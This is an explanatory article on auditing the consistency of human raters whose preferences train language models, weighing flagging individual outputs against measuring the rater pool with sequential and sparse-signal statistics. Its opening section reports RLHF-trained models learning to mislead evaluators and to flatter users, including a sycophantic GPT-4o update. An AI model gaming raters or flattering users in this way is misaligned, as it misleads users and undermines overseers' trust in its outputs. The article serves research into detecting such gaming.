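# Flagging individual AI outputs or measuring the rater pool: what invariance audits of human judgment can show

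## What an invariance audit measures and what it can report

An invariance audit tests the consistency of human judgment. An auditor shows people material they have already judged, changes only features that should not matter, such as the order of two answers or the day of the session, and records whether their verdicts change. Survey researchers have long repeated questions for this purpose. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether the data used to train AI models reflect real preferences, describes a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse asked people the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the two sets of answers correlated only weakly.

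In AI development, audits of human judgment test raters, the people whose judgments of language-model outputs serve as training data. An audit could identify the particular outputs that won approval by exploiting a weakness in the raters, or it could measure how susceptible the raters are as a group. There is disagreement about whether an audit can identify individual outputs at all, and about what that would require.

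### Preference verdicts and reward models

A verdict here means one rater's judgment of one output, or of one pair of outputs, on one occasion. A developer usually collects verdicts by showing a rater a question and two candidate answers and asking which is better. Some studies also ask how much better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, participants chose among five options from "A much better" to "B much better". Other studies ask for a score. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly had people rate each response on a hidden scale from 1 to 100.

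Human verdicts are too slow and expensive to collect for every output that a model produces in training. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs in imitation of the raters. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the verdicts:

P(rater prefers a to b) = σ(R(q, a) − R(q, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here q is the question, a and b are the answers, and R is the score. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that the rater prefers a is 50%. If a scores one point higher than b, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded verdicts as closely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called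 reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The formula treats a verdict the same way whether it tracks quality or something else. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: what the developer wants, such as a correct answer; what raters approve in limited time; and the automatic score that stands in for the raters during training. They trained a small language model against a reward model built from public preference data, then gave evaluators three minutes to judge each of its answers to questions about a long text. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%.

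Agreement with the user is the best-studied way this happens. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, if the formula above describes the raters correctly, the reward model scores agreement above correction on average exactly when the raters' average log-odds favour agreement. They also used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of questions that contained a user's mistake. The models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which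 can favour agreeable answers.

An exploiting output is one that gets a favourable verdict through features that influence raters but have no bearing on its quality. The output can be true, and the effect can be unintended. Flattery is an obvious candidate for such a feature. Length is a less clear one, since a longer answer may be better.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose a rater reads two answers, A and B, to a question about a medicine and prefers A. The auditor wants to know whether the rater chose A on its merits.

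1. **Reference verdict.** The auditor records the choice of A as the verdict to compare against. A single verdict will do, but it may be a slip. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, a study in which mathematicians compared proofs, showed twelve pairs three times each among 100 presentations and took each rater's majority choice as that rater's answer.

2. **Reordering.** The auditor shows the pair again with B in A's old place. Somani first converted every "left" or "right" into the identity of the proof, and an audit must do the same. A rater who picks the left-hand answer on both occasions has changed the verdict, though not the position of the click.

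3. **Paraphrase.** The auditor rewords the instructions, the question or the answer and keeps the meaning. This is the hardest probe to build, because someone must decide that the meaning has stayed the same. Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-similarity measure to find matching prompts in an existing dataset. On reading the seven pairs it produced, they judged only three equivalent.

4. **Later re-presentation.** The auditor brings back the original pair after a delay and hides the earlier choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* the delay was three days.

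5. **Count.** Each re-presentation is a probe, and a probe on which the verdict differs from the reference verdict is a shift. If the rater picks A after the reordering, B after the paraphrase and A again three days later, the output has one shift in three probes.

The number of shifts depends on rules that the auditor should set in advance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* counts a shift only when the rater changes sides, so moving from "much better" to "slightly better" for the same answer does not count. If raters give scores instead of choosing between answers, the auditor needs a threshold for how large a change must be to count. Ghafouri and colleagues set theirs at 15 points out of 100, about one standard deviation of the changes they saw within a single annotator.

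An audit can also report more if it keeps different kinds of probe separate. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. This design needs one fewer probe, but a changed rating could come from either the delay or the order. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests AI models as judges, counts each kind of change separately. GPT-4.1 changed 3 of 96 verdicts on plain repetition and 1 of 48 when the researchers paraphrased the rubric. When they reversed the order of the responses, it changed 7.7% of 1,500 verdicts on one benchmark and 26.3% of 350 on another. A combined figure would have hidden that reversal changed verdicts more often than repetition or paraphrasing did. The study also checks whether the changes favour the first or second position, which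 distinguishes a preference for a position from plain instability.

An auditor can rarely run these checks on existing data because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, raters in the widely used preference datasets seldom judge the same output twice. Someone has to plan and pay for the repeated ratings.

### The shift rate of an output, a rater and a pool

A shift rate is the probability that a probe produces a shift. These probabilities can be arranged in a grid with one row for each output and one column for each rater, where each cell holds the probability that the rater shifts on that output. The average of a row is that output's shift rate, the average of a column is that rater's, and the average of the whole grid is the pool's.

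One observed shift could mean that the output was manipulative, the rater careless or the whole pool unsteady, and the auditor cannot tell which from that shift alone. Somani used the repeated pairs to screen the raters, which are the columns, for consistency. Finding exploiting outputs means examining the rows instead, and each row needs several probes before its average means much. The signal from a single judgment can be faint. In Broukhim and colleagues' text condition, differences between the responses accounted for about 24% of the variance in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between raters and unexplained variation.

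Even an ordinary output has a shift rate above zero. If a rater chooses A over B with probability p, independently each time, two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A rater who chooses A 92% of the time therefore shifts on about 15% of probes, and one who chooses A 75% of the time shifts on 37.5%. If the two answers are equally good and the rater in effect chooses at random, the shift rate is 50% without any exploitation. Real raters behave roughly this way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 34 of 46 strong preferences pointed to the same side three days later, compared with 17 of 29 slight ones. Small effects of presentation matter most when the choice is close. Broukhim and colleagues found one such effect, a tendency to rate the second response somewhat higher than the first.

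The reference verdict can also be wrong. The rater who favours A on 92% of occasions will choose B on the other 8%. If the auditor records one of those B verdicts as the reference, 92% of later probes will count as shifts, and the output will look highly suspicious even if nothing is wrong with it. Using the majority of three verdicts as the reference reduces the chance of this error from 8% to about 2%.

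### A list of flags or a pool estimate

An audit can report flags or a pool estimate. A flag marks one output as an exploiting output that someone should remove, relabel or inspect. A pool estimate is a statistic across raters and outputs, such as the average shift rate, and does not identify individual outputs.

In an invented example, an auditor examines 10,000 outputs, each of which won its comparison. Of these, 200 (2%) are exploiting outputs. A probe produces a shift 15% of the time for an ordinary output and 45% of the time for an exploiting one. For simplicity, all outputs of a kind share one shift rate, and probes are independent of one another. The example also assumes that a verdict won by presentation is easier to upset by changing the presentation, but some exploiting outputs may win the same verdict under every probe.

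If the auditor probes every output once, the expected result is as follows.

| | Outputs | Shift rate | Expected shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 15% | 1,470 |
| Exploiting | 200 | 45% | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 15.6% | 1,560 |

The quality of a list of flags depends on its precision, the share of flags that are correct, and its recall, the share of exploiting outputs that it contains. If the auditor flags every output that shifted, 90 of 1,560 flags are correct, a precision of 5.8%. The list contains 90 of the 200 exploiting outputs, a recall of 45%. Exploiting outputs shift three times as often as ordinary ones, but ordinary outputs are so much more numerous that the auditor would flag about sixteen of them for each exploiting one.

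The error in a pool estimate is measured by its standard error and its bias. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and its own long-run average, caused by chance in sampling. Here it is about 0.36 percentage points, so the same 10,000 probes that gave a very poor list of flags place the pool's shift rate close to 15.6%. Bias is the distance between that long-run average and the true rate. For instance, if raters repeated their first answers from memory to seem consistent, the measured shift rate would be too low.

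Collecting more verdicts shrinks the standard error but does not reduce bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which stressful working conditions push raters' preferences in one direction. If 20% of verdicts come from raters under strain, and strain shifts the probability of a preference by 15 percentage points, the average shifts by 3 points however many verdicts the developer collects. Shared conditions also make raters less independent, which enlarges the standard error. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not yet have direct evidence that such strain affects preference data.

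For the same reason, a reproducible average can still be biased. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human preference data into random halves and found reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 in its two conditions. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), new groups of 30 participants re-rated 30 items, and their average ratings correlated with the originals at 0.98, or 0.97 with a slightly reworded prompt. Averages over many people can be this consistent even when individual judgments vary, and they would be just as consistent if every group shared the same bias toward flattering answers.

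An accurate pool estimate can also reveal little about exploitation. If the auditor replaced all 200 exploiting outputs with ordinary ones, the pool's shift rate would fall only from 15.6% to 15.0%, because it mostly measures raters' everyday inconsistency.

### The disagreement

There is disagreement about whether an auditor should try to flag individual outputs or only estimate properties of the rater pool. The argument for flagging is that, although one probe gives a poor list, the auditor can run more probes on the outputs whose verdicts shifted and clear most of the innocent ones. The argument for stopping at a pool estimate is that exploiting outputs are rare and shifts are common, so the verdicts give more reliable information about the raters than about any single output. A combined approach uses the pool estimate to decide how much suspicion a given number of shifts should raise.

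These positions are reconstructed from statistics, annotation research and work on reward models. No declared camp holds them, and researchers whose results support one have not necessarily endorsed it. Ghafouri and colleagues sort individual annotations by how much real preference they contain, and measure what happens to harm ratings when they leave out inconsistent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to look for drift across a whole workforce. Both address closely related questions, but neither asks whether a changed verdict can establish that a particular output is at fault.

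## The case for flagging individual outputs

In the invented example, one probe per output gave a list with a precision of only 5.8%. The case for flagging is that further probes on suspicious outputs can improve that precision. The methods for choosing which outputs to probe again come from work in statistics and data labelling on problems other than auditing raters.

### A sequential test for one output

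*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes the sequential probability ratio test, which does not fix the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the tester either accepts one of two hypotheses or takes another observation. The test was first used in manufacturing quality control.

An audit tests whether an output is ordinary, with a shift rate of 15%, or exploiting, with a shift rate of 45%. The auditor tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the output is exploiting, divided by their probability if it is ordinary. The ratio starts at 1. Each shift multiplies it by 0.45/0.15 = 3, and each unchanged verdict multiplies it by 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65.

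Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. After n probes with k shifts, the log-likelihood ratio is

L = k × ln(0.45/0.15) + (n − k) × ln(0.55/0.85) ≈ 1.10k − 0.44(n − k).

A shift adds 1.10 to the total, and an unchanged verdict subtracts 0.44. The shift counts for more because it is rare for ordinary outputs, while unchanged verdicts are common for both kinds of output.

The auditor sets two stopping boundaries by deciding how often to tolerate each kind of error. Suppose the auditor accepts a 0.1% chance of flagging an ordinary output and a 10% chance of clearing an exploiting one. The auditor flags the output if the likelihood ratio reaches 1/0.001 = 1,000 and clears it if the ratio falls to 0.1. On the log scale, the boundaries are 6.91 and −2.30. The auditor keeps probing while L stays between them.

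*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, contains the proof that these boundaries keep the errors within the chosen limits. Any sequence of results that ends in a flag is at least 1,000 times as probable for an exploiting output as for an ordinary one. The probabilities of all such sequences add up to at most 1 for an exploiting output, so they add up to at most 1/1,000 for an ordinary one. The same argument in reverse shows that the auditor clears an exploiting output at most 10% of the time.

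The limit on false flags has to be much stricter than the limit on misses because ordinary outputs are far more common. If the auditor allowed 5% for both errors, the list could contain 490 of the 9,800 ordinary outputs and 190 of the 200 exploiting ones, a precision of 28%. With limits of 0.1% for false flags and 10% for misses, the auditor can expect at most about 10 false flags and at least 180 correct ones. Precision is then about 95% and recall 90%.

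The table follows one output of each kind through the test. The sequences are invented, but they are typical of the two shift rates.

| Probes so far | Ordinary output: shifts | Ordinary output: L | Exploiting output: shifts | Exploiting output: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 1 | −1.08 | 3 | 1.99 |
| 9 | 1 | −2.38 (cleared) | 5 | 3.75 |
| 12 | – | – | 7 | 5.51 |
| 16 | – | – | 9 | 6.84 |
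| 19 | – | – | 10 | 7.07 (flagged) |

After three probes the two outputs have identical records, with one shift each. The ordinary output then receives six unchanged verdicts in a row, and the auditor clears it at the ninth probe. Verdicts on the exploiting output continue to shift on about half of its probes. At the sixteenth probe it is just short of the upper boundary. Two unchanged verdicts and another shift follow, and the auditor flags it at the nineteenth probe.

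The auditor clears most ordinary outputs quickly. An output that does not shift at all needs only six probes, and 38% of ordinary outputs are cleared this way. The total rises to 62% by the ninth probe, 75% by the thirteenth and 88% by the twentieth.

The average length of the test follows from Wald's identity, which the lecture notes also prove. The average change in L per probe, multiplied by the average number of probes, equals the average value of L when the test stops. For an ordinary output, L falls by about 0.21 per probe and usually has to fall by 2.30, which takes about 11 probes. For an exploiting output, L rises by about 0.25 per probe, and the test takes about 23 probes on average. The true averages are slightly higher because the last probe usually carries L a little past the boundary. An auditor who fixed the number of probes in advance would need about 42 for every output to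 stay within the same error limits.

According to a theorem in the lecture notes, no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one, whichever hypothesis is true. An auditor therefore cannot use fewer probes on ordinary outputs by choosing a rule that uses more on exploiting ones. All these figures assume that each probe provides independent evidence, which may not hold when the same people answer the same question again.

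### Searching thousands of outputs at once

An audit has to search many outputs for the few that are exploiting. Astronomers and geneticists face the same kind of search. In one genetic study, researchers searched 13,071 candidate genes for about 100 that matter to the replication of a virus. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) analyses a procedure for such searches. In its model, most of the p candidates have a true value of zero, a few have a positive value, called the signal, and every measurement contains random noise. The searcher has a fixed total budget of measurement effort and may divide it among the candidates in any way. Spending more effort on a candidate reduces the noise, just as averaging over more observations does.

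The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the total budget among a small number of rounds. In their simulations, Haupt and colleagues gave each round 75% of the previous round's budget, except for the last, which received as much as the first.
2. In the first round, measure every candidate crudely, with equal effort.
3. Drop every candidate whose measurement is not above zero. Noise alone is as likely to be negative as positive, so this removes about half of the candidates without a signal. It removes few of those with one, because a signal pushes the measurement upwards.
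4. Spread the next round's budget over the remaining candidates, measure them afresh and again drop those that are not above zero. The number of candidates roughly halves each time while the budget falls by a quarter, so each remaining candidate receives more effort than before.
5. After the last round, select the candidates whose final measurement is above a set threshold.

The saved effort adds up quickly. In one simulation with 16,384 candidates, 128 signals and six rounds, a searcher who does not adapt spends one unit of effort on each candidate. With the same total effort, Haupt and colleagues' schedule gives each candidate only about a quarter of a unit in the first round, but gives those that reach the last round more than six units each.

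Haupt and colleagues' theorem in *Distilled Sensing* concerns how strong a signal must be for the search to succeed at each of two tasks, localisation and detection. Localisation means finding which candidates carry a signal, and it succeeds when the share of false selections and the share of missed signals both approach zero. In an audit, this means that precision and recall both approach 100%. Detection means deciding only whether any signals exist.

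Without adaptation, localisation requires signal strength that grows like √(log p). Suppose there are p^(1−β) signals, with β between 0 and 1, each of strength √(2r log p) in units of the noise. As p grows, a simple threshold can localise the signals if r is greater than β, but no threshold can if r is less than β. The required strength rises because a larger search produces more extreme noise values, and a real signal has to stand out from them. Detection without adaptation also needs growth of this order when there are fewer than about √p signals.

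With Distilled Sensing, localisation succeeds if the signal strength grows with p, however slowly. Detection only requires the strength to exceed a constant, which depends on how much of the budget goes to the first and last rounds. The theorem requires about log₂(log p) + 2 rounds, a number that grows extremely slowly with p.

This result holds as p goes to infinity, so it does not guarantee any particular precision or recall for 10,000 outputs. The penalty for not adapting also grows slowly, because √(log p) rises only from about 3.0 for 10,000 candidates to 3.7 for a million.

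The simulations give a better idea of the benefit at realistic sizes. Haupt and colleagues ran the search 1,000 times with 16,384 candidates at several signal-to-noise ratios (the square of the signal's strength). At a ratio of 20, both Distilled Sensing and the non-adaptive search worked well. At 8, Distilled Sensing still worked well, but the non-adaptive search did poorly. At 2, Distilled Sensing found about 20% of the signals when 5% of its selections were false.

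Later work shows that no procedure can do much better. Castro (2014), in *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation*, proved limits on every adaptive search of this kind and found that methods such as Distilled Sensing come close to them. Identifying all the signals without error requires their strength to exceed roughly √(2 log s), where s is the number of signals. For 200 signals, this is about 3.3 times the noise. The formula does not include the number of candidates, so adding millions of ordinary ones does not raise the required strength, provided the budget grows in proportion.

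The case for flagging depends on how well an audit matches the assumptions behind these results. Signals must be rare, as exploiting outputs are in the example. The noise must be Gaussian and independent across measurements, including repeated measurements of the same candidate. The searcher must also be able to remeasure any candidate as often as the budget allows.

A single probe does not fit the Gaussian assumption, because it has only two possible results, a shift or no shift. It is also too crude for the first round, since Distilled Sensing depends on early rounds that remove many ordinary outputs and keep nearly all the exploiting ones. If the auditor probed every output once and dropped those that did not shift, the audit would lose 55% of the exploiting outputs. With ten probes per output, the auditor could drop those with at most one shift, which would remove 54% of the ordinary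 outputs and only about 2% of the exploiting ones.

Malloy and Nowak (2012), in *Sequential Testing for Sparse Recovery*, extended the theory to measurements that need not be Gaussian, so it covers yes-or-no results such as shifts. They ran a separate sequential probability ratio test on each candidate and asked how many observations per candidate a search needs to recover the exact list of signals. For a large search in which signals are rare, the minimum is about

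- log s / D₀ for a sequential search that treats every candidate alike, and
- log n / D₁ for a search that observes every candidate the same number of times,

where s is the number of signals and n the number of candidates. D₀ and D₁ measure how much evidence one observation provides on average, for a candidate without a signal and for one with a signal. In the example, they are the average changes in L from the sequential test, about 0.21 and 0.25.

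These formulas describe limits for large searches, but they give a sense of scale. To find 200 exploiting outputs among 10,000 without a mistake, the sequential search needs an average of about 26 probes per output and the fixed search needs at least 36. If the same 200 were among a million outputs, the sequential search would still need about 26, but the fixed search would need at least 54. The sequential search's advantage is therefore modest when 2% of outputs are exploiting and grows as they become rarer.

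Both the sequential test and these figures depend on knowing the two shift rates. An auditor can estimate the ordinary rate fairly well, because nearly all outputs are ordinary. The exploiting rate is much harder to estimate, because that requires a collection of outputs already known to be exploiting. A wrong guess can ruin the test. In Malloy and Nowak's example with Gaussian measurements, a tester who assumes twice the true signal strength gains no evidence on average from a candidate that has the signal, and the test can run for an arbitrarily long time.

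The same thing can happen with shifts. Suppose exploiting outputs shift on 28% of probes, but the auditor designed the test assuming 45%. L then has almost no tendency to rise or fall and wanders until it reaches a boundary. The lower boundary is much closer to the starting point, so the auditor would clear about three quarters of the exploiting outputs while believing that the risk of missing one was 10%.

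Malloy and Nowak's alternative, Sequential Thresholding, does not require the auditor to know the exploiting rate, only to know the ordinary rate and be confident that exploiting outputs shift more often. In its simplest form, the auditor takes new measurements of every remaining output in each round and drops those that fall below the median for ordinary outputs. Each round removes about half of the ordinary outputs, so the probability that one of them survives 19 rounds is about one in 500,000. The outputs that remain at the end form the list. For large searches, the full version needs no more observations, to a first approximation, than a test designed with the correct exploiting rate.

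Malloy and Nowak describe a similar rule that astronomers already use to search for extraterrestrial transmissions. The astronomers measure the energy from a star at one frequency up to five times and move on as soon as one measurement falls below a threshold. If all five exceed it, they pass the star and frequency to a human operator. An auditor could likewise treat a flag as a reason for someone to inspect an output.

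### Repeated labelling of doubtful items

Machine learning researchers have run experiments on a similar strategy for labeling data. Labels from non-experts are cheap but often wrong, so a developer may collect several for the same item. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) studied whether to spread the extra labels evenly or concentrate them on doubtful items.

Sheng and colleagues used twelve existing datasets with known answers and generated artificial labels that were correct 60% of the time. Every training item began with three labels. They then used each strategy to choose items to receive two more, repeating this many times. At each stage, they trained a classifier on the labels and measured its accuracy on items it had not seen. The averages over the twelve datasets were as follows.

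| How the next items were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every item in turn | 73.65% |
| Items whose existing labels left most doubt | 76.35% |
| Items on which trained models were least certain | 78.77% |
| Both kinds of doubt combined | 79.46% |

Choosing items by their existing labels and the combined strategy both did better than taking every item in turn on all twelve datasets. This supports the main argument for flagging, that extra verdicts are worth more on doubtful items. However, most of the improvement came from the trained models, which judged each item from its content. An audit that relies on shifts alone lacks this second source of information and is closer to the strategy that reached 76.35%.

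Sheng and colleagues also tried giving new labels to the items whose existing labels were most mixed. This helped at first, but in the long run it did worse than labeling every item in turn, because most of the new labels went to a small set of items. If labels are correct 60% of the time, an item with 600 positive and 400 negative labels looks very mixed, but its true label is almost certainly positive. An item that began with three identical wrong labels never received another. An auditor who always re-probed the outputs with the highest share of shifts would risk both mistakes. The sequential test guards against the first because it stops once the evidence is strong enough, and the limit on misses controls how often the second occurs.

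Real labelling errors may be harder to correct than the ones in these experiments. Every artificial label had the same chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent. Sheng and colleagues expected real labellers to make correlated errors and to find some items harder than others.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, dealt with differences in difficulty directly. They wanted to correct as many wrong labels as possible with a limited number of new ones. A trained classifier gives each image a score:

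score = how strongly the classifier disagrees with the current label − how uncertain the classifier is about the image.

Images that are probably mislabeled and easy to judge come first. Annotators then look at each selected image in turn until one label has a majority. Ambiguous images come later because they need many annotations to reach a majority.

Bernhardt and colleagues tested the method by simulation on CIFAR10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human labels each, and on a set of 26,600 chest X-rays. For each new label, the simulation drew at random from the labels people had given that image, so difficult images produced disagreement as they would in practice. The method corrected labels up to four times as effectively as choosing images at random.

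They also measured the effect on training. With 30% of the labels wrong, a standard classifier trained on 5,000 CIFAR10H images reached 64.1% accuracy, compared with 73.6% when all labels were correct. Relabelling about a third of the images raised accuracy to 68.4% when a standard classifier chose them, and to 70.9% when the classifier choosing them had first learned from unlabelled images. These gains recovered about 45% and 70% of the lost accuracy, respectively.

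Other researchers have used the idea on real data. In *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos*, they selected the 24,997 video frames on which a group of models made the largest errors and corrected the labels by hand.

All of this work concerns items with wrong labels. An exploiting output is harder to identify, because a high shift rate can also mean that the two answers were almost equally good. Bernhardt and colleagues had a classifier to estimate ambiguity, so they could subtract it from the score. An auditor would need a similar estimate of how close each comparison was, which the shift rate alone does not provide.

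## The case for measuring only the rater pool

An auditor who can run only five probes per output learns little about any one of them. The observed shift rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, and an ordinary output with a true rate of 15% will shift at least twice about 16% of the time. The same verdicts are much more informative when the auditor analyses them together, which is the case for measuring only the rater pool. On this view, an audit should report how often verdicts shift, how much the shift rate varies and perhaps how many exploiting outputs there are, but it should not name any of them.

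Statistical work on coins of unknown bias and on weak signals hidden in noise supports measuring only the rater pool. In an audit, each output corresponds to a coin, each probe to a flip and each shift to heads.

### Many coins, two flips each

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) studies a large number of coins, each with its own unknown probability of landing heads. Each coin is flipped t times, where t is small. The aim is to recover the distribution of these probabilities across the coins without identifying which coin has which probability.

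Their opening example uses two flips per coin. Suppose about a quarter of the coins give each of the four possible results: two heads, heads then tails, tails then heads, and two tails. Heads and tails balance, so the average bias must be close to one half. If the biases varied much around that average, more than half the coins would give double heads or double tails, because a coin with bias p gives one head and one tail with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. Only about half do, so nearly all the coins must be nearly fair.

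The coins look quite different when examined individually. A quarter of them landed heads every time, so the raw estimate of their bias is 100%. Anyone who listed these coins as biased would be wrong about almost every one.

In the invented audit, 2% of outputs shift on 45% of probes and the rest on 15%, so the average shift rate is 15.6%. If every output had that rate, 2.43% would shift on both of two probes, but because the rates differ, 2.61% do. Among 10,000 outputs, the excess is only about 18, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. Among a million outputs, the excess is about 1,760, more than ten times the typical effect of chance, so the auditor could be confident that shift rates vary. But only about 16% of the outputs that shifted twice would be exploiting, however many outputs the audit covered.

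### The moment method

Tian and colleagues measure accuracy by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is pictured as a heap of earth spread along the line from 0 to 1, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other. Work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. If every coin is fair and the estimate puts every coin at 0.45, the distance is 0.05. The raw estimates in the two-flip example put a quarter of the coins at 0, half at 0.5 and a quarter at 1, so their distance from the truth is 0.25.

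With t flips per coin, the raw estimates have an error of order 1/√t, even with unlimited coins. With enough coins, Tian and colleagues' method reduces this to order 1/t. If an auditor went from 4 probes per output to 16, the typical error of the raw estimates would halve, while an error of order 1/t would fall to a quarter of its size. The method improves only the estimate of the distribution, and t flips still generally leave the bias of any particular coin uncertain by an amount of order 1/√t.

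The method works through the moments of the distribution. The first moment is the average of p over all the coins, the second is the average of p², and the k-th is the average of p^k. It has three steps:

1. For each coin, take every possible set of k flips and find the share of these sets in which all the flips were heads. If a coin landed heads on 3 of 5 flips, the share is 3/5 for single flips, 3/10 for pairs and 1/10 for triples. For sets of four or five it is zero.
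2. Average these shares over all the coins. The chance that k particular flips all land heads is p^k, so the average is an unbiased estimate of the k-th moment.
3. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into a fine grid, and let a computer search for the distribution on the grid whose first t moments are closest to the estimates. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly.

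The search stops at t moments because t flips of each coin give no information about higher ones. A coin with bias p gives s heads with a probability proportional to p^s (1 − p)^(t−s), which is a polynomial in p of degree t. The share of coins that give s heads therefore depends only on the first t moments, so two populations that agree on those moments produce the same results on average.

For example, the shift rates in the invented audit have an average of 15.6% and a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. A population in which half the outputs shift on 11.4% of probes and half on 19.8% has the same average and standard deviation. Two probes per output cannot distinguish these populations, even with infinitely many outputs, although only the audit's population has a small group of highly unstable outputs. Three probes can, but the difference is small. Out of 10,000 outputs, about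 51 would shift on all three in the audit's population and 46 in the half-and-half population.

This is why the method needs so many coins. Tian and colleagues prove that, with n coins flipped t times each, the error is at most π/t plus a term that grows like 3^t and shrinks like 1/√n. At ten flips, 3^t is about 59,000, so it takes about 100 trillion coins to make the second term small. Even then, the first term is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also prove that no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4t) for every population.

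Their results on real data are much better than these guarantees. They took 25,156 airline flights with at least 50 records each and used only 6 or 10 records per flight to estimate how the probability of a late departure varied across flights. The estimated distributions closely matched the one from the full records. They also analysed about 8,000 litters of dogs to see whether some litters tend to be more male than others. The first two moments of this tendency were 0.497 and 0.249, close to the 0.5 and 0.25 expected if every puppy has an even chance of being male. They found no sign that the tendency varies, so an all-male litter is most likely luck.

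In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) found a method that also works with more flips. It chooses the distribution that makes the observed results most probable. With t flips of each of N coins, its error is of order 1/t when t is at most of order log N, and of order 1/√(t log N) over a long range of larger t. Moment matching fails in that second range because the high moments become too noisy to estimate.

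The calculation needs only the number of coins that gave no heads, one head, two heads and so on, so an auditor could delete every output's name before the analysis without changing the result. Vinayak and colleagues trace the problem to work in the 1960s by the psychologist Frederic Lord, who wanted to know how ability varied among people who had each taken a short test. The calculation is still used within larger methods. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) applies it repeatedly to estimate a typical distribution from a few draws from each of many distributions.

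For an audit, the main weakness of these guarantees is that the earth mover's distance gives little weight to a small group. If an auditor estimated a single rate of 15.6% for every output in the invented audit, the error would be only 0.012, even though this estimate omits the exploiting outputs. Because of the 1/(4t) limit, no method with fewer than 22 probes per output can guarantee a smaller error for every population. The recovered distribution describes most outputs better than the rare ones the auditor is looking for.

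### Knowing that signals exist without finding them

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, analyse the same kind of search for rare signals as Haupt and colleagues, but without adaptive measurement. They consider N scores, of which N^(1−β) contain signals of strength √(2r log N) in units of the noise, and the rest are pure noise. Locating the signals requires r to be greater than β.

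Deciding whether there are any signals at all is easier. It is possible for large N if r is above the detection boundary, which is

- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4, and
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

The mathematician Yuri Ingster first proved this result. Below the boundary, even the best test does little better than guessing. In *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, Klaus and Strimmer (2011) compare the detection boundary with r = β, which they call the identification boundary. Above a third boundary, the recovery boundary r = (1 + √(1 − β))², a search can find almost all the signals without error. The boundaries divide the possible combinations of rarity and strength into regions, like a phase diagram in physics.

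With β = 0.6, a collection of 10,000 scores contains about 40 signals. The boundaries are then as follows.

| What the searcher wants to do | Required r | Required strength, in units of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether there are any signals | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Pick out individual signals | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Find almost all of them without error | 2.7 | 7.0 |

If r is between 0.1 and 0.6, the searcher can tell that signals exist but cannot produce a reliable list of them. Donoho and Jin illustrated this with a simulation in which they generated a million noise scores and replaced 1,000 of them with signals of strength 2.04. This corresponds to β = 0.5 and r = 0.15, between the two boundaries.

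Noise alone would produce about 22 scores, give or take 5, above 4.08, which is twice the strength of a signal. The signals add about 21 more, and a count of 43 is strong evidence that signals are present. But those 43 scores make a poor list of flags, because only about half are signals and the other 979 or so signals are missing. Lowering the threshold to 2.04 brings in half of the signals, but also more than 20,000 noise scores. An auditor with these scores could truthfully report that the collection contains exploiting outputs, but would have no defensible list of flags.

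The test that Donoho and Jin propose, higher criticism, does not require the searcher to know how rare or strong the signals are. It develops an idea of the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young psychologist delighted to have found 11 significant results at the 5% level among 250 tests. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested testing the whole body of results with the statistic

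HC = √N × (share significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

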